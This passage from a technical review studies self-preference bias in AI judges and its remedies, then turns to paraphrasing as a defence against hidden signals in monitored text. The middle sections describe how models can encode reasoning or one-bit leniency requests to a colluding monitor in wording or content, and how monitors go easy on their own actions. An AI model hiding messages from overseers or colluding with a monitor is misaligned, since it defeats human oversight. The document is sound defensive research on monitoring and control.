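The fixed-answer measure can't show why a judge favours its own answer, because switching judges changes both how well the judge recognizes the text and what it considers a good answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours its own answers only because it likes cautious answers that cite treatment guidelines, it would rank the same answers just as highly if Claude had written them.

A comparison between related models offers a clue. Each of the four families in the study had two models, and the two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes the author itself. But if every judge counts equally, the two published averages are enough to separate the author from its sibling. Let a be the author's generosity compared with judges from other families, and b the sibling's. The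 sibling is one of the seven "other judges" in the main measure, so

a − b/7 = 1.22

(a + b)/2 = 1.27

which gives a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.16.

On this estimate, a sibling model that did not write the answer shows more than four-fifths of the author's bias. We would expect this if models in a family have similar preferences. It also fits the idea that judges recognize their family's style, since Desai and colleagues found that current models can often name the developer of the model that wrote a text, but almost never the version. It fits poorly with the idea that judges mainly favour text they recognize as their own individual work.

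### What rewriting could remove

The control group sets a rough upper limit on what rewriting can achieve on questions with a correct answer. A rewrite that preserves the meaning can't make the question easier, so it can remove at most the surplus, which is 18% of Llama 4 Scout's preference for its own wrong answers, about 10% for the average judge in the study, and up to about 40% for the strongest ones. The real limit is lower wherever part of the surplus comes from shared belief, which a faithful rewrite doesn't change either. The word swaps that removed 4% to 9% of harmful choices in four other judges are within these limits.

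Rewriting may reduce bias more on open-ended requests. Chen and colleagues cut their measure of bias by 30% to 60% in the four results they highlighted, but that measure includes errors from guessing. Ansari and colleagues did not rewrite any answers, so their study doesn't show how much of the bias in recent models depends on wording. A common style would hide a preference for certain phrasing or formatting, but not one for certain treatments or kinds of evidence, because a faithful rewrite has to keep those.

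### Outside judges and panels

The simplest alternative is to choose a judge from another model family. This addresses recognition, familiarity and family taste without altering the text. Choosing a different model from the same family would do much less, removing only about a sixth of the bias in the medical study on the estimate above. An outside judge can still share the author's mistaken beliefs, and it may be a weaker judge. When a ranking includes models from every major developer, there is also no equally capable outside judge.

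A panel spreads the influence of each judge. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from five families by majority vote on a test of following instructions. The panel was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, although some remained. A member's vote only matters when the other four are split two to two. If each of them wrongly passes a failed answer 30% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of a split is

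6 × 0.3² × 0.7² ≈ 0.26.

A member that is 10 points more lenient with its own work then makes the panel only 2.6 points more lenient. But real judges' errors are not independent, and voting cannot correct mistakes that most members share. Pombal and colleagues found that the quality of the members mattered more than the variety of model families. They also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should review the case.

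A panel still favours its most biased members if they vote on their own answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth of the eight models with an average rank of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Without each model's vote on its own answers, Sol's average becomes 4.67 and Sonnet's 4.47, so they change places. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel did, and that self-preference could shift a model's score by as much as 10 points.

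### Asking the judge a different question

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they assessed each one separately, either with a number or against yes-or-no criteria. Direct comparison may make it easier for a judge to recognize its own answer. Separate assessment also removes any effect of the order of the answers.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still had the judge compare the answers, but separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression more easily than five specific decisions.

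To measure the effect, they used pairs of answers to 100 everyday requests that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted a baseline from pairs written by two other models. They intended the baseline to remove general tastes for style or length, but it can't. It counts every pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

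With that reservation, structured comparison reduced self-preference in all four high-bias judges tested, by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, while the other three judges' fell by less than 20% on average. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original procedure was a direct comparison or separate scoring, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to the five criteria. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, however, judges were about equally biased with and without a list of criteria.

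Yang and colleagues also found that eight of their 20 judges favoured their own answers, while nine favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most self-critical, but both Claude models in the medical study favoured themselves. An operator should therefore check whether a judge favours its own answers on the task at hand before correcting for that bias.

Asking the judge to reason before it decides doesn't reliably reduce its bias. With the control group in place, written reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points but raised Qwen2.5 14B's surplus on mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning slightly increased some judges' bias, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from greater reasoning effort on their instruction-following test.

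### Changing the judge itself

Developers who can access a judge's internals have another option. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values a model computes at one of its layers, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, built such vectors to make Llama 3.1 8B stop favouring its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's. One method averages the model's internal values over biased verdicts and over unbiased ones, and takes the difference:

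v = average(unbiased verdicts) − average(biased verdicts).

The other method starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it until the model gives the desired verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues used a panel of three outside models to decide which verdicts were correct. They built each kind of vector twice, once from prompts that named each summary's author and once from prompts that didn't. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts.

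| Method | Biased verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts for its own summary reversed | Correct verdicts for the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaging, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjustment, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjustment, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaging vector with hidden authors corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, but the averaging vectors also made the judge vote against its own summary almost regardless of merit. In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, with 30 biased, 40 correctly favoring the judge's own summary and 30 correctly favoring the other, this vector would correct 29 verdicts and make 42 correct ones wrong. Fine-tuning would correct 15 and make 7 wrong, so on these numbers it is the better remedy, even though it corrects fewer biased verdicts.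 A prompt that reminded the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased verdicts.

These results come from one small judge and one task. Barzdukas and colleagues also used no control group, so some of the "biased" verdicts were probably ordinary mistakes. Operators who rent a closed model can't use steering.

Training can also make two models more alike. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 dialogues. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. Both models presumably came to write similarly and prefer similar answers. This is evidence that training data shapes the bias, but few operators could retrain every model they want to compare.

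### Adjusting for length and format

The last option leaves the judge and the texts alone and corrects the results afterwards. Length is the obvious thing to correct for. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in the simulated consultations the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. If several judges have ranked the same answers, an analyst can fit a model such as

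rank of answer i by judge k = aᵢ + bₖ × log₂(length of i) + c × own,

where "own" is 1 if judge k wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The term aᵢ captures the quality of the answer and any liking for length that all judges share. The term bₖ captures how much more, or less, judge k cares about length than the others do. What remains in c is self-preference that length doesn't explain. The analyst can add similar terms for headings, lists or other formatting. In the code experiment by Barkhordar and Thapa, a term for docstrings would probably have absorbed much of Claude Haiku's apparent self-preference, because that judge favoured documented code whoever had written it.

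Ansari and colleagues did not estimate each judge's preferences separately, but their results suggest that length wouldn't explain the bias. When their own answers were longer than usual, judges favoured them less on the clinical questions but more in the consultations. Adjusting for a judge's preference for length could also mislead if the judge has a good reason for it, such as detecting omissions that other judges miss.

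The method needs verdicts from several judges, because a single judge's bias can't be separated from the quality of its own answers. An operator who already has several judges could more easily leave out each one's votes on answers from its own model family.

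## Removing hidden signals before a monitor reads the text

Paraphrasing removes most of the information that researchers have deliberately hidden in text, usually leaving less than two bits per answer. That is too little for a model to conceal a long chain of reasoning, but it could be enough to tell a cooperative monitor to let an action pass. Signals carried by the content of a text can survive any faithful rewrite. Monitors can also be lenient toward their own model's work without receiving a hidden signal, and in that case using a fresh prompt helps more than rewording the text.

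### Planting a message and trying to recover it

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) introduced the standard way to measure what paraphrasing removes. The paper studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other models can check this reasoning for problems, but a model might store some of its steps in its choice of words and use them later in the same text.

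To show that a model can hide reasoning in its wording, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to encode the result of an intermediate step in its choice of a stock opening sentence. The model had to infer a user's political views from an indirect biography and give answers that matched them. Its answers matched about 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Choosing the opening sentence at random gave no such gain, so the gain came from the information in the choice and not from the extra words. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn the method properly, and Roger and Greenblatt thought it unlikely that models of the time hid reasoning without being trained to.

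Without natural cases to study, they wrote programs that hid messages and measured how much survived a paraphrase. Each test had four steps:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A rewriter, acting for the defender, paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the string from the paraphrase.
4. GPT-4 compares the answer with a reference answer, both before and after the paraphrase, to measure its quality.

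The last step limits both the model and the rewriter, because training would weed out a model that wrote poor answers to hide messages, and nobody would use a rewriter that ruined good answers. The questions were 256 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored how good the working looked, whether or not the final answer was right.

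Some of the programs slightly shifted the probabilities of the author model's word choices. Others prompted the model to place information in a particular part of the answer. The programs could run long calculations and use secrets shared in advance, which gave them an advantage over any 2023 model working alone. Roger and Greenblatt therefore treat their results as a conservative estimate of what a model could hide, although they accept that a much more advanced model might find better methods.

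### Capacity

The *capacity* of a hidden channel is the average number of bits that a text still delivers after rewriting. Roger and Greenblatt estimate it from the length of the message, n bits, and the fraction of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly, f. They treat every other case as a complete failure, in which any wrong message is as likely as any other:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

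A perfect channel would deliver all n bits. The two subtracted terms measure how unpredictable the decoder's output is, even to someone who knows the original message. Suppose the decoder recovers a 30-bit message intact 5% of the time:

f log₂(1/f) = 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.22

(1 − f) log₂((2³⁰ − 1)/(1 − f)) ≈ 0.95 × 30.07 ≈ 28.57

C ≈ 30 − 0.22 − 28.57 ≈ 1.2 bits.

For long messages, the result is close to f × n, which would be 1.5 here. The true figure is a little lower because the decoder can't distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

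In this example, one answer in twenty delivers all 30 bits and the other nineteen deliver nothing, so the average of 1.2 bits doesn't describe a typical answer. The formula can also underestimate capacity because it counts a message with only one or two wrong bits as undelivered. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and reached the same conclusions.

### What survived the paraphrase

Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most still delivered more than 1 bit. For scale, Llama 2 7B's word choices amounted to about 780 bits when it answered an everyday instruction.

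The loss in quality from paraphrasing depended on the task and was small in mathematics. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased answers by GPT-4, a stronger model, the paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. They were also better than new working that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit GPT-4's final answer, so GPT-3.5 was evidently using GPT-4's text rather than solving the problems again. On everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered measured quality by 8%, presumably because the quality of such answers depends partly on their wording.

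An operator can avoid this drawback by giving the paraphrase to the monitor and the original to the user. The paraphrase then needs to preserve whatever would reveal harm, which a quality score doesn't measure. In one set of instructions they tested, Roger and Greenblatt gave the rewriter the user's question and told it to keep only the information relevant to answering it. This is a sensible way to remove padding that might carry a message, but it can also remove evidence of harm. If an agent asked to sort a user's emails also forwards a confidential document, the forwarding is irrelevant to the request, so the rewriter could omit it even though the monitor needs to see it.

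### The trusted weaker rewriter

A rewriter that can read a hidden signal may preserve it, either deliberately or because it treats the signal as part of the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a rewriter too weak to do this. In most of their experiments, GPT-4 hid the messages and GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. A weaker model can often do the job because rewording an answer is easier than producing it. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time.

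The rewriter's model family may matter as well as its strength. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked other models to extract a fact from it. Ordinary versions of GPT-4.1 came closer to the trained model's performance than versions of GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 is the newer model. Related models may have similarities that help them read each other's codes. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that the gap may arise because GPT-5 has stricter safeguards against such requests. Still, a weaker model from an unrelated family looks like the safer choice of rewriter.

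Weakness has a price, because the rewriter must notice anything it can't safely copy. A faithful paraphrase will repeat an invented name or an arbitrary-looking number, and either could contain a message. Suppose that such an item carries n bits, and that the rewriter and the intended receiver each notice it with probability q, independently of one another. The message gets through when the receiver notices it and the rewriter doesn't:

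C ≈ n × q × (1 − q).

For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, this is 2.7 bits per answer. A rewriter that catches nine messages out of ten is therefore not good enough against a receiver that detects them at the same rate. Roger and Greenblatt added a filter in which another model scored how suspicious each answer looked. The filter penalized blatant cases, but a method designed with it in mind still delivered about 2 bits on average without looking suspicious.

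The rewriter also has to understand the text. The order of two function calls in a program may be essential, or it may be arbitrary, in which case it could carry a hidden bit. A rewriter that can't tell which must either leave the order alone or risk breaking the program. It may also understand the text but be unable to produce a substitute, such as a different large prime number for cryptographic code. These problems will grow if author models improve faster than the models that developers can trust not to hide signals. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem when the difference in ability is very large.

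Their test also favours the defender in one respect. They assume that a developer will train the rewriter after the author model is finished, so they didn't try methods that exploit a particular rewriter's mistakes.

### Testing whether a model relies on hidden reasoning

Paraphrasing can also help show whether a model has hidden anything in its text. Roger used it this way in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). A scratchpad is the text in which a model reasons before answering. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 scratchpads into a standard style, all from math problems that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved correctly. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.

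The copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer problems if the original wording contained useful hidden steps. But the two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a standard set of problems, which suggests that hidden reasoning didn't contribute significantly to the model's performance. Anthropic later repeated the test with 9,000 scratchpads from Claude Mythos Preview, using Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite them, and again found very similar scores.

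A simpler test would be to paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still reasoning and see whether its answers get worse. But the unfamiliar text may distract the model even if its reasoning contains no hidden signals. In an exploratory experiment, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7%.

The training test can miss a hidden signal, as Anthropic acknowledged from the start. If the rewriter leaves the signal in place, or consistently changes it into another form, both copies can learn from it and will score about the same. This possibility is harder to dismiss because the rewriter in both tests was another Claude model. Anwar and colleagues add that the copies might fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. That seems unlikely for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the copy trained on its original scratchpads performed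 nearly as well as the model itself, so a missed code could explain at most the small difference between them.

A larger limitation for monitoring is that the test measures success at mathematics. Removing a message that asks a monitor for leniency wouldn't lower the score, because the message doesn't help solve the problem. The scratchpads also came from mathematics problems, where a model has little reason to address a monitor. The results are good evidence against a hidden working method in these models, but they provide very little evidence about hidden messages.

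Developers also cannot assume that the results will hold for later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Signals carried by content

Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to struggle when the signal lies in *what* a text mentions. In the running example, an answer might support option C by citing either the brother's missing letters or a neighbour's remark. If both are good evidence, the choice between them can carry one bit. A rewriter can reword the sentence about the letters, but replacing them with the neighbour's remark would change the argument.

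Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. A model summarized each application and then, in a separate run, used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The data was rigged so that the right decision always depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary didn't state. The financial facts alone pointed to the right decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers then trained versions of the model to mark the applicant's nationality in the summary and to use the mark when deciding. Two marks were in the layout, two in the wording or grammar, and two in the meaning (which facts the summary covered or how it interpreted them).

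All six versions made the right decision every time when they saw the original summaries. The researchers then had the untrained base model rewrite 1,000 new summaries for each signal, following either of two sets of instructions. The milder set, adapted from the one in Anthropic's 2025 test, asked for a standard style with all details kept. The stronger set told the rewriter to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the decisions were still right:

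| Where the signal was | After mild rewriting | After strong rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, signal A | 100% | 61% |
| Layout, signal B | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, signal A | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, signal B | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, signal A | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, signal B | 100% | 100% |

A defender wants these figures to be near 50%, the level of guessing. Mild rewriting achieved that for only one signal. Strong rewriting did much better on layout and wording, though the 38% result still leaves some of the signal usable, because a receiver could be right 62% of the time by reversing its decisions.

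Strong rewriting replaced more than two-thirds of the word pairs in those summaries but left the signals in the meaning almost untouched. Better instructions couldn't correct this, because a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves any signal that is part of it.

Strong rewriting also damaged the content. In a check of 100 pairs for each signal, a model judged that paraphrases written under the stronger instructions preserved the financial facts and other details in 84% of summaries, compared with 97% under the milder ones. Exact sums became approximate, and one rewrite presented an annual expense figure as monthly, overstating expenses twelvefold. The same base model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

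The errors also leaned toward acceptance. Anwar and colleagues gave summaries with no hidden signal to a model that knew none of the codes. After strong rewriting, the model accepted 74% of the applications that deserved acceptance, up from 71%, but rejected only 59% of those that deserved rejection, down from 67%. The vaguer wording had removed some of the reasons to reject. A monitor could become more lenient in the same way if a rewriter blurred the details that made an action look harmful.

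These signals came from explicit training, and each had a single purpose. A code that a model developed during ordinary training might be less regular and easier to break. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would.

### The steganographic gap

If nobody can be sure that a rewriter has removed a signal, a defender needs another way to check. *Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Anwar and colleagues propose to detect it by comparing how useful a text is to two readers. The *receiver* is the model that may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do the same task, with and without the text, and for each of them

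usable information = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it.

The *steganographic gap* is then

gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information.

The normalized gap is the gap divided by the receiver's usable information. It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use code words for heads and tails while tracking a series of coin flips. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a sentinel that didn't know the code by only about 4. The gap was 48 points, or 0.92 when normalized. Another sentinel, which had learned some of the code words, gained 37 points, and the normalized gap fell to 0.29.

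The measure also worked on the loan summaries, where all six signals produced a gap of 27 to 52 points. Strong rewriting reduced the gap to 13 points or less for the four signals in layout and wording, and made it negative for two of them. The gap barely changed for the two signals in the meaning, going from 48 to 42 points for one and from 28 to 30 for the other. A developer could use the gap to test a rewriter before relying on it.

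An unfamiliar style can inflate the gap. One of the layout signals came with long, analytical summaries, and the sentinel, which was used to short lists, was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries. So rewriting can help an honest reader as well as hinder one that knows the code.

Anwar and colleagues used the same idea to train a better rewriter. They rewarded a small model for reducing the gap on the coin-flip task and penalized it when its paraphrase changed the receiver's answer. The model closed the gap almost completely by restating the hidden information in words the sentinel could understand. A similar rewriter trained without the reward for reducing the gap did not close it. This kind of translation is ideal for hidden reasoning, because a person or a trusted model can then read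 the steps. But if the message is meant for the monitor, the monitor can still read it, so a separate trusted model would have to read the translation and flag the message.

The gap also has limits. The auditor has to choose a task on which the hidden information would make a difference, and a receiver that suspects a test may deliberately do badly. Monitoring makes both problems worse. A monitor that obeyed a hidden request for leniency would flag fewer harmful actions than an honest sentinel, so measuring how well each flags harm would give a negative gap. The auditor would have to ask about something else that the message reveals, and a colluding monitor would have a strong incentive to answer badly.

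The gap also does not measure signals that any capable model can read. In another version of the loan task, the researchers trained a model to write about one group of applicants in a negative tone and the other in a positive tone. The untrained base model predicted the loan decision from these summaries as well as the trained model did, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. A favourable tone could influence a monitor just as openly, without a hidden code.

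### Why one bit may be enough

Hidden reasoning needs many bits, each available when the next step calls for it. A monitor's verdict can be as simple as "flag" or "allow", and a message that decides it needs only one. For a one-bit message, the capacity formula becomes

C = 1 − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

If the monitor reads the bit correctly 90% of the time, the capacity is about 0.53 bits. A request for leniency read this reliably would therefore count as about half a bit, well under the limit of 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt considered low enough to make hidden reasoning mostly useless. Their result is consistent with the failures that Anwar and colleagues found, because each signal in the loan summaries carried at most one bit but still settled the decision. For this reason, Anwar and colleagues argue that a signal's effect on decisions matters more than its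 size.

Longer texts can also carry more hidden information. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 100-kilobyte transcript of an agent's work could carry about 300 bits. For reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points, so that little hidden information passes from one part to the next. This helps because each hidden step depends on earlier ones. Paraphrasing this way helps less when the reader is a monitor, which can read the whole transcript at once and combine weak traces from every part.

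A defender can instead give the author model fewer free choices. Roger and Greenblatt propose penalizing the model when it picks an unusual example where a textbook one would do, and setting coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary decisions. An operator could also show the monitor the original and the paraphrase in separate prompts and compare the verdicts. If the monitor allows the original but flags the paraphrase, either the wording affected its judgment or the rewriter changed something important, and a person should look at both. This comparison would catch a signal in the wording but miss one in the meaning, because the paraphrase would preserve it and both verdicts would be wrong.

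The researchers planted the signals in all these experiments, and they did not observe a model spontaneously sending a message to a monitor.

### Leniency that needs no message

Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges favor predictable text. A monitor with the same bias could be lenient towards its own model's work without recognizing the author or decoding a hidden signal. Paraphrasing the work with an unrelated model would make it less predictable and might reduce this leniency. However, the experiments on monitors suggest that how an operator presents the text matters more.

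Khullar and colleagues found that models rate actions more favourably when those actions appear in their own turn of a conversation. They also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rate code patches written by GPT-5. In a fresh prompt, the two models gave similar ratings. When the patch appeared in the monitor's own turn, GPT-5 rated its own patches higher than before, mainly those that failed their tests. The text of a patch was the same in both settings, so GPT-5's style alone can't have caused the leniency.

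Style may still have contributed, since the bias was strongest when the monitor had written the patch itself. An experimenter could test this by paraphrasing the patch's description and restyling its code while leaving both in the monitor's turn. Operators can already avoid most of the bias by moving the action to a fresh prompt, without changing its text.

Developers can easily miss this problem if they test a monitor on stored examples. One monitor distinguished another model's working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, even when they appeared in the monitor's own turn. Its accuracy dropped only on patches it had written itself, by 10 points when it rated them in the same reply and by 7 when it rated them in a later turn. A few ratings changed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh prompt, but 0 after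 it had apparently made the disclosure itself. Ratings also shifted towards greater suspicion, but five to ten times less often. Giving a model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude, rather than another company's model, produced it. The transcripts showed an agent at work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts attributed to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview by less than 0.1, which was not significantly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

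This is reassuring about labels, but it doesn't cover recognition from style. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't among the graders so that none would grade its own work. Desai and colleagues found that recent Claude models almost always recognize text from their own family when asked, so a monitor may not need a label to identify a transcript as probably written by Claude.

*The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, reviewed code and did not rate their own company's more favourably. The experiment covered only 25 to 30 tasks, each repeated five times, so it could have missed a small bias. The result agrees with what Khullar and colleagues found for fresh prompts, where monitors were not noticeably more lenient toward code just because their own model had written it.

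## What rewriting changes in the meaning

A verdict on a rewrite applies to the original only if the rewrite keeps its meaning. Current models usually keep the main facts of a short text, but they often make a claim sound more or less certain than its author did. In the fullest test of the procedure, rewriting consumer complaints into one standard style nearly closed two style-related gaps in one system's decisions, but it reversed two gaps in another's and did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable.

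### The parts of fidelity

Suppose the competitor in the running example defends option C with "He probably leaves to find his brother, because the letters stopped three weeks ago." A rewrite can go wrong in six ways:

| Part of fidelity | A rewrite that fails to keep it |
|---|---|
| Facts | He probably leaves to find his father, because the letters stopped three weeks ago. |
| Numbers | He probably leaves to find his brother, because the letters stopped three months ago. |
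| Certainty | He leaves to find his brother, because the letters stopped three weeks ago. |
| Reasoning | He probably leaves to find his brother. The letters stopped three weeks ago. |
| Tone | I guess he's off to find his brother, since the letters dried up three weeks back. |
| Quality | He probably leaves for brother-finding, because of three weeks' stopped letters. |

Each of the usual checks misses some of these changes. The one that takes the least compute compares embeddings of the two texts, as Chen and colleagues did, and it barely registers changes in certainty. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and a hesitant one while keeping the science the same. The confident versions contained 0.8 hedges (words such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words and the hesitant ones 13.6,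 yet their embedding similarity to the originals was 0.999 and 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. A separate measure of factual consistency showed a larger difference, with scores of 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hesitant ones.

An entailment check tests whether one text supports another. In the version that *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses for summaries, a model compares each summary sentence with the whole source and answers yes or no. The score is the share of sentences that the source supports. A summary may leave things out, so one direction is enough. A rewrite may not, so it needs two scores:

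additions score = share of rewritten sentences that the original supports

omissions score = share of original sentences that the rewrite supports

The additions score falls when the rewriter drops a "probably", because the original does not support the stronger sentence. It does not fall when the rewriter inserts one, because the original still supports the weaker sentence, so only the omissions score can reveal that change. Neither score measures tone or clumsy writing.

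Because a sentence can also contain several claims, some checks have a model split both texts into single claims and compare those. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo et al., 2026) tested such checks on correct answers corrupted in four steps. In an answer about American independence, for example, July 4 was changed to August 5, and by the last step the answer described the colonies as escaping Spanish rule. The claim-by-claim scores tracked the increasing corruption more closely than a model's grade for the whole answer did. But this method is weaker on reasoning, because splitting an argument into claims can lose the logical connections between them.

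An ordinary program can check whether a rewrite keeps the original's numbers and names. *POaaS* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts, lists the numbers, quoted passages, links and names in the original and counts how many reappear. A text with ten such items can lose two before this check adds a penalty. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a stricter rule for mathematics questions: the model must paraphrase again until all the numbers match. Both checks would pass a rewrite that swapped two people's debts, because the same numbers would still be there.

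For code, the usual check is to run the program before and after rewriting, as Mahbub and Feng did, but a small set of tests can miss changes in behavior. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output at least once, and the programs' existing tests missed about a fifth of these. If every equivalent rewrite passes the existing tests, the published counts imply that 202 of the 2,807 passing rewrites, or 7%, still behave differently from the original. The rate may be lower for restyling, which is a milder change than speeding a program up.

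Human readers can judge all six parts, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Mahbub and Feng's annotators compared the quality of answers before and after two-word swaps. With larger rewrites, a comparison of quality can hide a change in meaning, because readers may like the new version better. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had revised, above all for clarity and excitement. If the judge is supposed to grade the author's own writing, even an improvement makes the rewrite unfaithful. Asking readers whether two texts mean the same thing is better, but people disagree about that too. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 129 annotators judged which of two sentences sounded more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

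### Complaints in one standard style

The remaining check is to have outside models list the factual differences between a text and its rewrite. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) combined such an audit with a test of how rewriting affects decisions. Two models rewrote complaints about financial companies from a public US database, each in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. A decision system then chose no action (tier 0), a non-monetary fix (tier 1) or money (tier 2). GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in a college-educated or upper-class style.

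Priest then tried to remove these gaps. For 500 complaints in all 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini first rewrote each version in plain, neutral, polite English with the events in chronological order, and then decided the remedy. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each remedy, scored the same standardized texts. The table gives the average gap between groups, in tiers:

| System | Gap | As written | Standard style |
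|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High minus low social class | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev | Old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev | College minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's two gaps fell by 94% and 87%. Both were small to begin with, and the reductions look weaker when measured by who received money, with the education gap falling from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points and the class gap only from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. The same rewrite reversed Jev's two gaps and left them nearly as large, giving it a new bias.

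A rewrite could also close gaps by making all complaints bland, so Priest checked whether the systems still responded to facts. For 200 complaints, he had GPT-4o-mini make one version that added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another that blamed the writer's own mistake. He then compared the difference in outcome between the two versions before and after standardizing:

retention = difference after standardizing / difference before standardizing.

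With one standard style, retention was 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev. Averaging the outcomes over three standard styles gave 96% for both. But the changes of fact were drastic, so a rewriter could lose a minor qualification in many complaints without changing these figures.

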